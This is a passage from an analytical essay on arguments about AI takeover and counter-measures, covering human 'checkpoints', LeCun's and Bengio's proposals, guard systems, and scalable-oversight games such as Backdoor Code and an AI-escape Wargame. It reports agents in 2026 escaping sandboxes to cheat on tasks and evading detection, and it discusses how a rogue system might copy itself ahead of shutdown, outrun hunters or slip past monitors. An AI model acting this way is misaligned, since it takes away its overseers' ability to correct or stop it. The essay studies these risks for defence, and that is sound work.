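They object mainly to the fourth premise of the argument for domination, that a far more intelligent system can turn its intelligence into power. They distinguish capability, what a system can do, from power, its ability to change its environment. A system's power depends heavily on what people allow it to control, so people can let its capability grow while limiting its power, for example by restricting its permissions or requiring human approval for important actions.

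Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that machines can greatly surpass people at many important tasks. They consider chess a poor guide because few real tasks expose human limits so clearly. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests.

Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion experiments partially test that prediction. The AI's advantage over coached debaters disappeared when it was limited to human length and speed, which suggests that the advantage came more from volume than from superhuman skill at argument. That fits the sceptics' view, but anyone using such a system for persuasion would not limit it this way. The experiments also did not involve persuading anyone to make a serious sacrifice.

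Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a system would have to prove itself on minor tasks before anyone trusted it with major ones. A machine that took its instructions absurdly literally would fail early. This is a strong reply to Bostrom's example of a machine that turns the Earth into hardware for a calculation, because we would expect some warning. The argument is weaker against a system that behaves well until it is strong enough to misbehave.

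Slow adoption of AI by hospitals and factories also limits only the power that people choose to give it. The OpenAI agents that hacked into another company's servers were still being tested, and no institution had decided to give them that access.

### The checkpoints

A related argument is that people would have several chances to stop a dangerous system before it could dominate them. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) calls these chances checkpoints, and restates this argument and two others common in the media as premises and a conclusion. The paper finds little evidence for one of the others, that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. That argument is about priorities and could be sound even if domination were likely, whereas the checkpoints argument bears directly on whether people would lose control.

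Pinker writes that one can always imagine a malevolent, all-powerful and tamper-proof computer, and that the way to deal with it is not to build one. Blake Richards and colleagues argued in 2023 that a superintelligence would depend on people for energy and computer chips and would therefore have reason to keep them alive, at least until people had fully automated the economy. Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice if computers tried to exterminate them, and then turn the computers off. He has since said that AI could threaten humanity's existence, mainly through malicious use.

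Swoboda and colleagues assemble five checkpoints from such statements. People decide whether to build a superintelligence, whether to give up control of the resources it needs, whether to automate the whole economy, and whether to give it access to weapons of mass destruction. If it becomes a threat, they can still try to shut it down.

Swoboda and colleagues think a superintelligence would be more capable than every checkpoint after the first assumes. Since a superintelligence by definition exceeds people at planning and persuasion too, they infer that it could probably obtain resources without human help. It could make money in financial markets and hack into military networks. It would also anticipate a shutdown and copy itself beforehand.

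Part of this reply assumes what it should prove. A superintelligence is by definition better than people at finding plans, but it does not follow that a winning plan exists. No intelligence can beat a careful child at noughts and crosses, because the game has no winning line against correct play. The real world leaves far more room for cleverness, but the two sides disagree about how much more. Richards and colleagues claim that a system without an automated economy would have no way to do without people. Answering them would require describing a way, which the definition of superintelligence does not do.

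The examples go some way towards that, but each shows only how a system might get past one checkpoint, and most lead to another that still involves people. For instance, hacking might give a system access to a military network, but many weapons also need people to load or launch them.

One of their points does not depend on superior intelligence. A system might become so much a part of power grids and financial networks that shutting it down would cause widespread disruption. People would have gone past the checkpoints themselves as they slowly came to depend on the system. The off switch would still work, but the disruption would be too severe for anyone to use it.

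Swoboda and colleagues find the first checkpoint more promising but doubt that people would use it. Developers may not recognise a dangerous system in advance, because AI models have gained new abilities unexpectedly and researchers still understand little about how the models work. Developers would also have to cooperate. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, called for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful systems, but no leading AI company joined.

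Events in 2026 are somewhat more encouraging. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra and paused training of its most capable systems, which shows that a company can recognise a problem and stop, at least for a while. But the checkpoint requires every developer to stop. If ten developers each had a 95% chance of stopping and decided independently, the chance that all ten stopped would be 0.95^10, or about 60%. A law or treaty could raise that chance by making the decisions less independent.

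### LeCun and Bengio in 2026

The incidents of 2026 did not change LeCun's mind. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that poor oversight and bad design had caused them and that they were "totally preventable". He said the agents had done "exactly what they've been asked to do" and the sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, were leaky. By contrast, Bengio said in September 2026, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, that agents had acted "against instructions", escaped containment to cheat on their tasks and tried to avoid detection.

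The two descriptions are compatible if the agents pursued their assigned task but broke the limits that came with it, as the coffee robot does. LeCun's account therefore supports Russell's reasoning about goals, even though LeCun uses it to argue that better engineering would solve the problem.

A better sandbox may well have prevented these incidents. But Swoboda and colleagues discuss a more general argument, that AI threatens humanity only through human failings and that reducing those failings is enough. If every disaster counts as a human failing because somebody could have built a better sandbox, the claim is true of any technology and does not help us estimate how likely the failing is. Even OpenAI, one of the most experienced developers in the world, had a sandbox that leaked.

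Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports LeCun as saying that almost none of today's AI agents can predict the results of their actions, which "might be dangerous". He wants to replace them with what he calls objective-driven AI. Such a system would have a world model, which predicts what would happen if the system took a given action in the current state of the world. The system would use these predictions to compare plans and search for one that achieves its goal. Guardrails would rule out any plan whose predicted results break them. LeCun says such a system could do nothing except pursue the goal people give it and "*must* abide by" the guardrails.

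This improves on the penalty in the coffee model because no number of cups can make up for breaking a guardrail, so designers don't have to work out how large the penalty should be. But guardrails are still difficult to word. If one requires that the owner can always switch the robot off, a robot that talks its owner out of wanting to do so still complies. The guardrail is also only as reliable as the world model, since a plan will pass if the model fails to predict its harm.

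LeCun expects engineers to solve such problems as they did in aviation. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* summarises his view that future systems will be "safe by construction", with a risk comparable to that of aeroplanes. But aviation became safe partly because engineers studied crashes, and LeCun mentioned in 2019 that early jetliners had lost wings. Engineers can learn from AI failures in the same way only if the early ones are survivable.

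At an event in Seoul in October 2026, LeCun said that AI progresses gradually across many fields, so a system with superhuman powers could not suddenly appear and rule humanity (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). Gradual progress would give people more warnings and more time to correct mistakes. It would help less if stronger systems failed in ways that weaker ones had not, and people could still gradually become dependent on AI.

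Bengio would rather separate prediction from goals, and LeCun has called his own recommendation "the exact opposite" of Bengio's. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in April 2026, Bengio described systems that make predictions but have no goals, hidden or otherwise. He acknowledged that people want agents with goals and are building them. For the short term, he proposed using his predictors to improve the monitors that companies already place around agents they do not trust.

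Both proposals rely on a machine that can predict harm. LeCun would build the predictor into the agent, but the agent's search for a successful plan might then find one whose harm the predictor misses. Bengio would keep the predictor outside the agent, in a system that gains nothing if the plan goes ahead, but a company would then have to be willing to stop its agent when the predictor warned of harm.

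## The case for a counter-system of equal intelligence

A counter-system could itself stop a dangerous agent, without waiting for the agent's owner to act on a warning. LeCun proposed such a system in the last of his five replies to Russell's coffee robot example, more than three years after first describing the idea as a joke.

### LeCun's two versions

The joke was a Facebook post from early 2016. *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces it with the mock computer tags LeCun put around it, which label it "not being really serious".

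LeCun wrote that engineers were already good at building machines with superhuman ability in very narrow fields. A $30 toy could beat its owner at chess, and other programs could pick out one face among millions. Nobody knew how to build an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do almost any mental task a person can. If somebody built a malevolent one, LeCun argued, people could respond with a narrow AI designed only to destroy it. With the same computing resources, the narrow AI would win because it would use all of them for this goal, while the AGI would have to use some of its own to take over the world.

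Muehlhauser treated the proposal as a joke and replied to the rest of the post. He objected that nobody he knew of was worried about a malevolent machine, and that the worry was about a machine that harms people while pursuing some other goal. This is also a problem for the narrow AI, though Muehlhauser did not say so. It would have to recognise evil AGIs to destroy them, and the coffee robot looks like any other coffee robot until it disables its switch.

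When LeCun repeated the proposal in 2019, in the *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, he left out the tags. He claimed that a second machine built solely to neutralise an evil superintelligent one "will win every time", again with similar computing resources. His reason was that "specialized machines always beat general ones", whereas in 2016 he had argued that the AGI would lose because it had to divide its effort.

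Either of the two reasons, divided effort and specialisation, could fail without the other. Divided effort affects how much compute each side devotes to the fight, while specialisation affects how much each side gets out of the same compute. A rogue system could stop dividing its effort by temporarily dropping its other tasks. It would still be at a disadvantage if specialists always win, but that claim needs testing because fighting a superintelligence may not be a narrow task like chess.

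If LeCun's counter-system is narrow, it would need as much compute as the rogue system and exceptional skill at one task, but not equal general intelligence. That would make it easier to build than a second superintelligence and probably less dangerous to own. LeCun did not describe how such a machine would work. In the same debate, he said the participants were "arguing about the sex of angels" without even the beginnings of a design for autonomous machines of any real intelligence.

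### Protector robots and an AI police

In the debate, Zador made the more modest suggestion that people might build "protector robots" whose only aim would be to prevent other robots from killing people. They would be at least as well armed as the coffee robot. He argued that their existence would make attacking people riskier, so a robot that weighs its options would be less likely to do it. He did not claim that the protectors would always win.

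The coffee model shows how good a protector has to be. As before, q is the chance that someone switches the robot off before it delivers, and e is the cost of preventing this. Let r be the chance that a protector catches the robot interfering and stops it, in which case it delivers nothing. Its expected reward is 1 − q if it behaves and 1 − r − e if it interferes, so interfering is better only when

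q > r + e.

If the robot has a 5% chance of being shut down and interfering lowers its reward by 0.01, a protector that succeeds 10% of the time is enough to deter it. The robot can expect a reward of 0.95 if it behaves and 0.89 if it interferes. Unlike the penalties LeCun wanted to write into the objective, this deterrent grows automatically with the size of the job. A robot with 1,000 cups to deliver loses all 1,000 if a protector stops it at the start.

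Deterrence is much weaker when the robot expects to be switched off anyway. Suppose its owner plans to replace it next week, which puts q at 90%. A protector then has to succeed at least 89% of the time to deter it, because the robot has little to lose. This is a problem for companies that retire their AI models every few months. Deterrence also depends on the robot estimating r correctly. If it wrongly thinks it can evade the protectors, it will not be deterred, and they will have to defeat it.

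Russell found Zador's solution "frankly terrifying" and joked that the National Rifle Association, the American gun lobby, would approve. LeCun answered that defensive systems would be more like police than an army, with "jurisdiction" over AI systems and not people. He also described them as a late step, for use if the safeguards in a machine's objective failed, which he considered unlikely.

The comparison with the police is helpful because it gives the counter-system less authority than ability. A traffic officer may be strong enough to break into a house but has no right to do so. In practice, though, the counter-system may not be able to act against AI systems without also acting against people. Stopping a rogue system that has hired contractors and opened bank accounts means dealing with the contractors and the banks. Human police and courts would have to do that part of the work, at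 human speed, unless the counter-system were given power over people, which would remove LeCun's limit.

### Hunters and watchers

LeCun's narrow AI is a counter-system that disables a rogue system after something has gone wrong. Somebody first has to establish that the system is rogue. The counter-system must then find every computer the rogue system is running on, including any it has rented or broken into. It has to choose how to disable each copy, such as by cancelling its passwords, deleting its files, blocking its connection or asking the building's owner to cut the power. Then it has to search again, because a single missed copy could start the whole process over.

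The hunter can lose some encounters with a rogue system and still stop it, but it has to win often enough. Suppose the rogue system doubles its number of copies each day, and the hunter then removes a fraction f of them. Each day multiplies the number of copies by 2(1 − f), so the number shrinks only if the hunter removes more than half. If the hunter removes 60%, the number falls by a fifth each day, and a thousand copies will last about a month. If it removes 40%, the number grows by a fifth each day until the rogue system runs out of computers. A fairly small difference in skill could therefore decide the outcome, and slowing the copying would help as much as improving the hunter.

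A watcher is a counter-system that checks another system while it works, ideally before any harm occurs. One kind of watcher checks conduct. The working system submits each planned action, and the watcher predicts the result, then either allows the action or holds it and alerts a person. People could do this for a system that takes ten actions a day, but not for one that takes ten thousand an hour. A watcher of similar speed and ability might be able to.

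The watcher's best advantage is that taking control of anything important would require many steps, and the watcher may need to catch only one. If a plan has 30 suspicious steps, even a poor watcher with a 10% chance of noticing each one has only about a 4% chance (0.9^30) of missing them all. But this assumes that the chances are independent, and they would not be if the same blind spot hid every step. A clever system would also look for a plan with fewer suspicious steps.

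LeCun suggested another kind of watcher. When Bengio worried that machines might one day surpass people in ways that foil any attempt to give them harmless objectives, LeCun replied that people could then build similarly powerful AI systems to set those objectives, "sort of like the discriminator in GANs". A GAN, or generative adversarial network, is a pair of programs that learn by competing. The generator makes, say, pictures of faces, and the discriminator tries to tell them from photographs of real people. Each time the discriminator succeeds, the generator adjusts to make more convincing pictures, and the discriminator then has to get better at spotting them.

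To judge conduct, the discriminator would learn from examples what people consider acceptable. It would score the working system's behaviour, and the working system would learn to raise its score. When the working system found a way to score well by doing something people disliked, they would add that case to the examples and retrain the discriminator. This would avoid the weak point of LeCun's written safeguards, which was that people had to put all their wishes into words. Bengio answered that programs used as judges tend to be biased.

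A hunter needs some sort of watcher to find its target, and a watcher that can only raise the alarm needs a hunter or people to act. Any serious version of LeCun's proposal would probably combine the two.

### A balance among many systems

A third form of the safeguard relies on many separate systems of similar strength, with no designated guardian. They would hold one another in check, and any that went rogue would face all the rest. This idea was part of the original case for OpenAI.

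The *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* include an email of 25 May 2015 in which Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, told Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a Manhattan Project for AI, whose technology would belong to the world through some kind of nonprofit.

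Greenspun (2023), in *Elon Musk and the founding of OpenAI*, describes the dinners at which the founders discussed whether it would be safer to have a few AI systems controlled by big corporations or many independent ones. They decided on many, reasoning that independent AI systems could work together to stop bad ones, as people work together to stop evil actors. Musk told the journalist Steven Levy that the best defence against misuse was "to empower as many people as possible to have AI".

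Musk also hoped that each system would be an extension of its owner's will. In an excerpt from Levy's interview in Afflictor's *We Want AI To Be Widespread*, he compares this to email and phone apps, which make people "effectively" superhuman without seeming separate from them. According to Elektor Magazine, Altman said that humanity restrains its villains because most people are good, and that "many, many AIs" would probably stop the occasional bad actor in the same way. He thought this more likely than a single AI a billion times more powerful than anything else.

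Altman's argument depends on the good systems being about as strong as the bad ones, and on their owners using them for protection. Suppose a million people have equally capable systems and 1% of those people mean harm. The other systems outnumber the hostile ones by 99 to 1, but most will be used for other tasks, such as accounting or homework. If only one in a hundred is used for protection, the two sides are about equal. Human societies have the same problem, and they deal with it by paying some people to be police officers.

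OpenAI's founders also had to decide how widely to spread a technology that could do harm. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduces the launch statement of 11 December 2015, which called for AI to be as broadly and evenly distributed "as is possible safely". The version on the company's website, dated the same day, has only "as possible" (OpenAI, 2015). The word "safely" makes a large difference, because a founder who took it seriously might distribute very little.

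OpenAI did not remain the open nonprofit described in its launch statement. It adopted a "capped profit" structure in 2019 and received $1 billion from Microsoft the same year. Fortune (2023) quotes Musk's complaint that the company he had intended as an open-source counterweight to Google had become closed and was "effectively controlled by Microsoft". Altman disputes that description. Still, when OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra on safety grounds, it relied on the kind of central control the 2015 plan was supposed to avoid.

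Altman still has this hope, though he has not kept the original plan. At a public event in San Francisco in November 2025, he acknowledged that AI "could go really wrong" and said he hoped there would be "way more good AI that can counteract the bad", according to Axios' *Sam Altman on the promise and peril of AI* (2025).

### Brin's rivals

The novelist David Brin, a physicist by training, argued in WIRED's *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else* (2023) that the only method that has ever restrained powerful people is making them compete and expose one another's cheating. Lawyers do this in court, companies in markets and scientists in journals. Brin proposed making AI systems police one another in the same way, because he expected them soon to be too fast for people to follow, so that only other AI systems could catch them.

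Rivalry is impossible if nobody can tell the rivals apart. Brin thought most people imagine AI in one of three forms: a few systems that belong to giant corporations or governments, a mass of copies that spread everywhere, or a single all-powerful machine. He likened these to feudalism, chaos and despotism. None of them contains separate individuals whom anyone could hold responsible. He therefore wanted people to encourage AI systems to become distinct individuals of roughly equal strength, and he described how this might work:

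1. Each powerful system keeps a "soul kernel", a kind of identity document, in one particular piece of computer hardware.
2. Customers and other AI systems can check the kernel before they deal with the system, and they refuse to deal with any system that has none.
3. A system that exposes another's wrongdoing receives a reward, such as more memory, more processing power or access to physical resources.
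4. A system found guilty under some form of due process can lose its kernel, and with it the trust of everyone it deals with.

Weaker systems would need a stronger one that has a kernel to vouch for them. Brin saw an advantage in not having to define bad behaviour in advance, because rivals would have a reason to look for whatever people turned out to dislike. The method could also keep working after the machines became too capable for humans to inspect.

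However, a system that is especially good at exposing others will keep earning processing power until it is no longer roughly equal to them. Brin (2023) offers a partial answer in *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?*, proposing that systems that grow and behave well should be allowed to reproduce by dividing into smaller ones, so that the competition stays fair. He admits that this "could be tricky". A large system might prefer to stay large, and somebody would then have to make it divide.

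Brin agreed with a reader of his blog who warned that competition could turn into an AI arms race and would need rules and referees. But a balance that needs referees loses some of the independence that made it attractive. People will have trouble following the competition well enough to referee it, and someone would have to watch any machines that did the job instead.

Refusing to do business with unregistered systems would hurt a rogue system that needs to hire contractors or rent computers, but it would do less against one that steals what it needs. Brin expected cheating and did not claim to prevent it. "I don't know that it will work," he wrote, adding that nothing else possibly could. Brin (2026) still calls this kind of competition the only method that ever tamed human predators. His evidence comes from contests among people, who can't copy themselves and have broadly similar abilities.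 He asks for laws and incentives that would make AI systems resemble people in both respects.

### Bengio's plan B

Bengio, who is far more worried about rogue systems than LeCun is, made the most developed institutional proposal. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, Bengio (2023) argued that good regulation would reduce the danger but not remove it, because some countries will have weak rules, some companies and armies will cut corners, terrorists will ignore the rules, and governments may write the rules badly or too late. He considered even a tiny remaining risk unacceptable because the possible harm includes human extinction. He therefore argued that humanity needs a "Plan B" of research into defensive AI.

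He argued that the defence should be an AI because, against an enemy smarter than people, it makes sense to have help that is also smarter than people. He gave the example of a cyberattack by millions of computer viruses, coordinated in a way no human team could devise. Existing defences are designed for human attackers and would probably fail.

Bengio proposed that a group of democracies fund a network of independent, nonprofit laboratories whose only mission would be to defend humanity against rogue AI. The rules would forbid them to use their technology for military or economic dominance. An umbrella organisation would coordinate the laboratories, set safety standards and perhaps pool their computers. He wanted to link this organisation to a body such as the United Nations so that rich countries would not hold all the power.

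The laboratories would share their results with one another but keep their defensive methods secret from everyone else. Bengio reasoned that a rogue system with internet access could read any published defence and plan around it. Its makers would also probably have worked from the latest published research, so unpublished advances would let the defensive systems surpass it. His plan is nearly the opposite of Musk's advice to give AI to as many people as possible, though OpenAI's launch statement lists Bengio as an adviser. Both plans are meant to prevent one system or one owner from dominating, but Bengio would spread the technology only among institutions that watch each other.

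He wanted several laboratories so that there would be no single point of failure. If one country's democracy collapsed or one laboratory accidentally created a rogue system, the others could respond with comparable systems. The rogue system would then face "several good AIs of at least equal capability".

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of five laboratories in the network has a 10% chance of producing a rogue system. If the chances are independent, the chance that at least one will do so is 41%, compared with 10% for a single laboratory. But the chance that three or more will do so, leaving the good systems in a minority, is under 1%. The network makes an accident more likely but an unopposed accident much less likely, which is worthwhile if the good systems can contain the bad one.

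The laboratories' chances would not be independent, because a mistake in a method they shared could affect all five. Sharing would also expose the network's secrets to a rogue system that arose inside one of its laboratories. The defenders would then lose the advantage of secrecy and have to rely on their numbers. Bengio still needs the laboratories to share, because otherwise one might pull so far ahead that the others could not restrain its system.

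He gave two reasons for keeping companies out of the network. A company has to win customers, so it would be reluctant to share important discoveries. It would also want to sell AI that acts by itself, which is less safe than AI that cannot. Governments have their own temptations, and he thought their funding should come with terms that several democracies had agreed on.

Bengio wrote that nobody yet knows how to make an AI system that is guaranteed to be safe, and that the defenders might themselves go rogue, by accident or because an operator seized control of them. He therefore proposed research on how to build them safely, alongside regulation and work on safety in general. His *Proposal for a Multilateral Network of Public Good AI Research Labs* presents this plan as a precaution worth taking even if the catastrophe is improbable.

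### What favours the defender

A person can accept nearly all of the argument for domination and still think a counter-system would prevent it, because a superintelligence would gain lasting power only if nothing of similar ability opposed it.

LeCun's point about divided effort is better than his joke made it sound. Suppose a rogue system and a hunter each have 100 units of compute. If the rogue system uses 60 to make money and gain influence, it has only 40 left to protect itself, while the hunter can use all 100 against it. The rogue system could match the hunter by using all 100 for protection, but it would then get no closer to controlling anything, and people would have more time to find its computers and unplug them. The hunter can therefore succeed without destroying the rogue system, by forcing it to use its compute on defense.

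This works best if the hunter has already found its target. Until then, the hunter has to spend much of its effort searching through innocent systems, and a patient rogue system can build up its protection before it tries to gain power. If LeCun is right about specialists, a program that only searched might help, since it could become very good at finding rogue systems.

The rogue system would also face people who already had powerful AI on their side. Vinge's jailers were too slow for their prisoner, but an AI system working for the jailers could keep up. The relevant capability gap is then between the rogue system and the best system that people can still rely on. If each new model is only somewhat better than the one before, last year's models may be good enough to guard this year's, particularly if several of them work together. People could also use earlier models to fix weaknesses in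 banks and power grids before a rogue system tries to exploit them.

Finally, the defenders start with control of the hardware and the law on their side. LeCun pointed out that people can physically modify a machine's firmware, the basic software built into its hardware. A counter-system working for a government could openly ask a data centre to cut the power or a court to freeze an account. A rogue system has to get the same kind of help by deception, theft or payment, and it loses that help when people discover who is asking. Without help from a superintelligence, AISI's staff ended the runs in which agents had attacked outsiders.

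The developer of a rogue system will usually still have a copy of it. A counter-system could test that copy thousands of times in a closed environment to learn how it hides and what it overlooks. The rogue system, meanwhile, may know little about the counter-system. The secrecy Bengio proposes would preserve this advantage, but the advantage would shrink if the rogue system changed itself after escaping or stole a copy of the counter-system.

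These advantages are real, but each depends on circumstances that people might not be able to arrange. The proposal as a whole needs five things to be true:

1. Equal intelligence is enough to win, so that a counter-system no more capable than the rogue system can reliably stop it.
2. Defence is not at a disadvantage, so that protecting people does not take far more skill and resources than harming them.
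3. The counter-system is trustworthy, which means that it neither goes rogue itself nor joins the system it is supposed to restrain.
4. The counter-system exists in time, before a rogue system has become too powerful to stop.
5. People keep control if the counter-system works, and can still correct it or switch it off after it has won.

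## What equal intelligence is worth in a contest

Whether equal intelligence is enough to win is partly a question about odds, and chess players have a standard way to calculate them. The chess master Arpad Elo devised a score, the Elo rating, that turns the difference between two players into each one's chance of winning. If a guard has rating G and its adversary has rating H, the guard wins with probability

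1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

The 400 is a convention, and only the difference between the ratings matters. When the ratings are equal, the exponent is zero and the guard wins half the time. Each 400 points the guard is behind multiplies the odds against it by ten. A guard that is 400 points behind wins one contest in 11, or about 9%, and one that is 800 points behind wins one in 101.

A guard that is as intelligent as the system it guards against loses half its contests if the game is even. Chess is nearly even, because both players have the same pieces and the same aim. A penalty kick in football favours the kicker, who usually scores even when the goalkeeper is just as good a footballer. Guarding and escaping are also different jobs, so a guard may have an advantage or a handicap unrelated to its intelligence.

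Rating points can express that advantage too. If the game itself gives a guard a 400-point advantage over an equally intelligent opponent, the guard wins 91% of the time. With 800 points it wins 99% of the time, and with 1,200 points, 99.9%. Expecting an equal counter-system to stop rogue systems reliably means assuming an advantage of about this size. LeCun claims that a specialised machine would always beat a rogue superintelligence, which would require an even larger advantage.

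LeCun's earlier reason was that a rogue system would have to divide its effort. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), a study of how AI agents use computing time, helps to measure how much this matters. An agent that uses ten times as much compute on independent attempts at a task gains exactly 400 points. This is because, when two sides make attempts of the same average quality and the best attempt wins, a side with ten attempts to the other's one will have the best attempt ten times out of 11.

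The hunter in the earlier example, with 100 units of compute against 40, could make 2.5 times as many attempts, so it would win about 71% of the time. It would need 99 times as much compute as its opponent to win 99% of the time. A hunter that learned from its failed attempts might do better, but the rogue system might also learn from its own.

### Specialists and generalists

LeCun's other reason was specialisation. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun, made the fullest case for it in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). They argue that a system with limited energy will do better by using it on a few tasks than by spreading it over many. Training on several tasks can also make a system worse at each when the tasks compete for the same capacity. Their main example is AlphaFold, a program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which made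 dramatic progress because its designers built it for that one problem. They think it highly unlikely that a machine that both predicts protein shapes and folds laundry would beat a specialist at either task.

They also rely on the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which shows that no single learning method is best across all possible problems. This supports LeCun's claim less than it seems to, because those problems include countless ones that nobody will ever face, and the theorem doesn't show that a specialist will beat a generalist at any particular one. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on related tasks can help, and that a general system may match a specialist if it develops specialised parts internally. A rogue superintelligence might develop such parts, or write its own narrow program to fight the guard.

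LeCun's best evidence comes from chess. *LLM CHESS* (2025) rated OpenAI's o3, the strongest general language model it tested, at about 758, far below master level. Specialised chess programs easily beat the world's best human players. In *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025), a language model trained on chess reached an estimated 2630, compared with about 1750 for the general model GPT-3.5 Turbo. With a gap of 880 points, the specialist should score over 99% against the general model. These estimates depend heavily on how researchers set up the games, which is probably why the older GPT-3.5 Turbo has a much higher rating than o3.

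Newer general models play better. *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (2026) reports 20 games in which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was about level with the chess program Stockfish. But the researchers had limited Stockfish to a rating of 2200, and Gemini only had to choose from a list of moves Stockfish supplied.

Programming contests are a harder test of LeCun's claim because each problem is new. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares a specialist with general models that came before and after it. To make the specialist, OpenAI gave its general model o1 extra training in programming and added a hand-designed procedure for choosing which answers to submit. This raised its rating on CodeForces, a contest website with ratings much like Elo's, from 1673 to 2214. With a 541-point lead, the specialist should beat the original about 96%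 of the time.

OpenAI's next general model, o3, had no hand-designed procedure for contests and reached a rating of 2724. On the problems from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school pupils, o3 scored 395.64 out of 600 and the specialist scored 213. Both were limited to 50 submissions per problem, and a gold medal required about 360 points. These results show that a better generalist can overcome a large advantage from specialisation. They do not refute LeCun's exact claim, because he assumed that the two machines would have similar computing resources, and OpenAI had used far more to train o3.

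*Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern with newer models. The researchers trained two Nemotron models, made by the chip company Nvidia, on contest problems. With a single attempt at each problem from the 2025 olympiad, the smaller model's score rose from 21.7% to 48.5%. That beat the 45.5% the larger model scored before contest training, though the larger model uses about 18 times as many parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) at once. Training raised the larger model's score to 50.7%. But two general models scored higher. GLM 5.2, from another developer, scored 66.0%, and the model that wrote the worked solutions used to train the Nemotron models scored 55.3%.

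Ficek and colleagues then built a system specifically for the 2026 olympiad. It scored 535.4, ahead of the best human contestant's 498.27, in an unofficial run under the same limits on time, submissions and internet access. The system was compared with people, so the result doesn't show whether a specialist system would beat an equally advanced general one. In earlier tests with the same method, partial marks after each round of submissions helped the models improve their next answers, but a guard system would rarely get such clear feedback from a rogue system.

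Specialisation is therefore an advantage when two machines start out equal, and it can be overwhelming when the rules are fixed, as in chess. It's less clear that it would help much against a rogue superintelligence, which could keep changing what the guard has to be good at. A program that excels at finding stolen passwords may be useless once its opponent starts hiring contractors. Goldfeder and colleagues want people to build systems that can quickly learn to do any useful task better than people do. A rogue system with that ability would be especially difficult for a specialist to counter.

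### Four games between a guard and an adversary

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) used games to study scalable oversight, in which a weaker system supervises a stronger one. In each game, an adversary tries to get away with something and a guard tries to stop it. The researchers had 14 language models play against one another, though two of the models each missed a game. They rated each model separately as guard and as adversary so they could see whether a game favoured one role. For general ability, they used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one.

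The researchers expected skill at a game to depend on general ability in three stages. A model below some minimum cannot play properly, so small gains in ability make no difference. Above that minimum, its skill rises steadily until it plays perfectly, after which more intelligence doesn't help. They found this pattern in a simple counting game that has a known winning strategy. If restraining a rogue system were equally simple, a competent guard would do as well as a brilliant one, and the rogue system's extra intelligence would give it no advantage.

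The four oversight games were more complicated:

- In Mafia, five villagers act as guards and try to identify the one player who is secretly working against them.
- In Debate, two adversaries argue for opposite answers to a question, and the guard decides which is right.
- In Backdoor Code, the adversary hides an unwanted function in a computer program, and the guard checks the program.
- In Wargames, the adversary plays an AI system trying to escape from a fictional company, and the guard plays the company's monitor. A third model narrates the story and decides whether the system escaped.

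Engels and colleagues then estimated how often a guard would succeed against an adversary 400 points above it in general ability.

| Game | Guard's skill as general ability rises | Adversary's skill as general ability rises | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Rises | Stays about level | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Rises faster than the adversary's | Rises | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Rises slowly | Rises faster than the guard's | 10.0% |
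| Wargames | Rises | Stays about level | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the other games only because a judge who guesses is right half the time. These estimates already allow for a chain of intermediate guards wherever that would help, so the prospects of a guard that is 400 points behind are not good in any of the games.

In every game except Backdoor Code, the guard's skill rose faster than the adversary's as general ability increased. If that continued, a guard would become more likely to beat an adversary of equal general ability as both improved.

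In Backdoor Code, the guards began with an advantage, but adversaries gained more from greater intelligence than guards did. In an invented example, a guard might have a 200-point advantage over an equally intelligent adversary today. If each extra point of general ability raised the adversary's skill by one point and the guard's by half a point, the advantage would be gone after both had gained 400 points of ability. A guard of equal intelligence could therefore be enough at one level of intelligence but not at a higher one. The stronger adversaries did better mainly because more of their altered programs worked at all. Guards caught the working ones about as often as they caught those of weaker adversaries, which makes the result less worrying.

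All these estimates go well beyond the evidence. The models' general ratings ranged from 1103 to 1377, a difference of 274 points, so the researchers couldn't test a 400-point gap. They assumed that skill would keep rising in a straight line. They ran most of the games between February and April 2025, with models that are now far behind the best available. The general ratings also depend partly on which answers people like, which isn't the same as intelligence.

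Engels and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. They told the models to act as adversaries but did not train them to be deceptive. The hidden functions in Backdoor Code were simpler than those in real attacks, and playing an escape in a story is very different from carrying one out. The Debate experiment did not allow for the possibility that both adversaries might cooperate to mislead the judge. The narrator in Wargames also tended to repeat certain details, such as a fictional scientist who appeared in 12% of the transcripts. The researchers suggest that stronger adversaries did no better in that game because all the models used similar strategies. If so, the result may not apply to an adversary that invents new ones.

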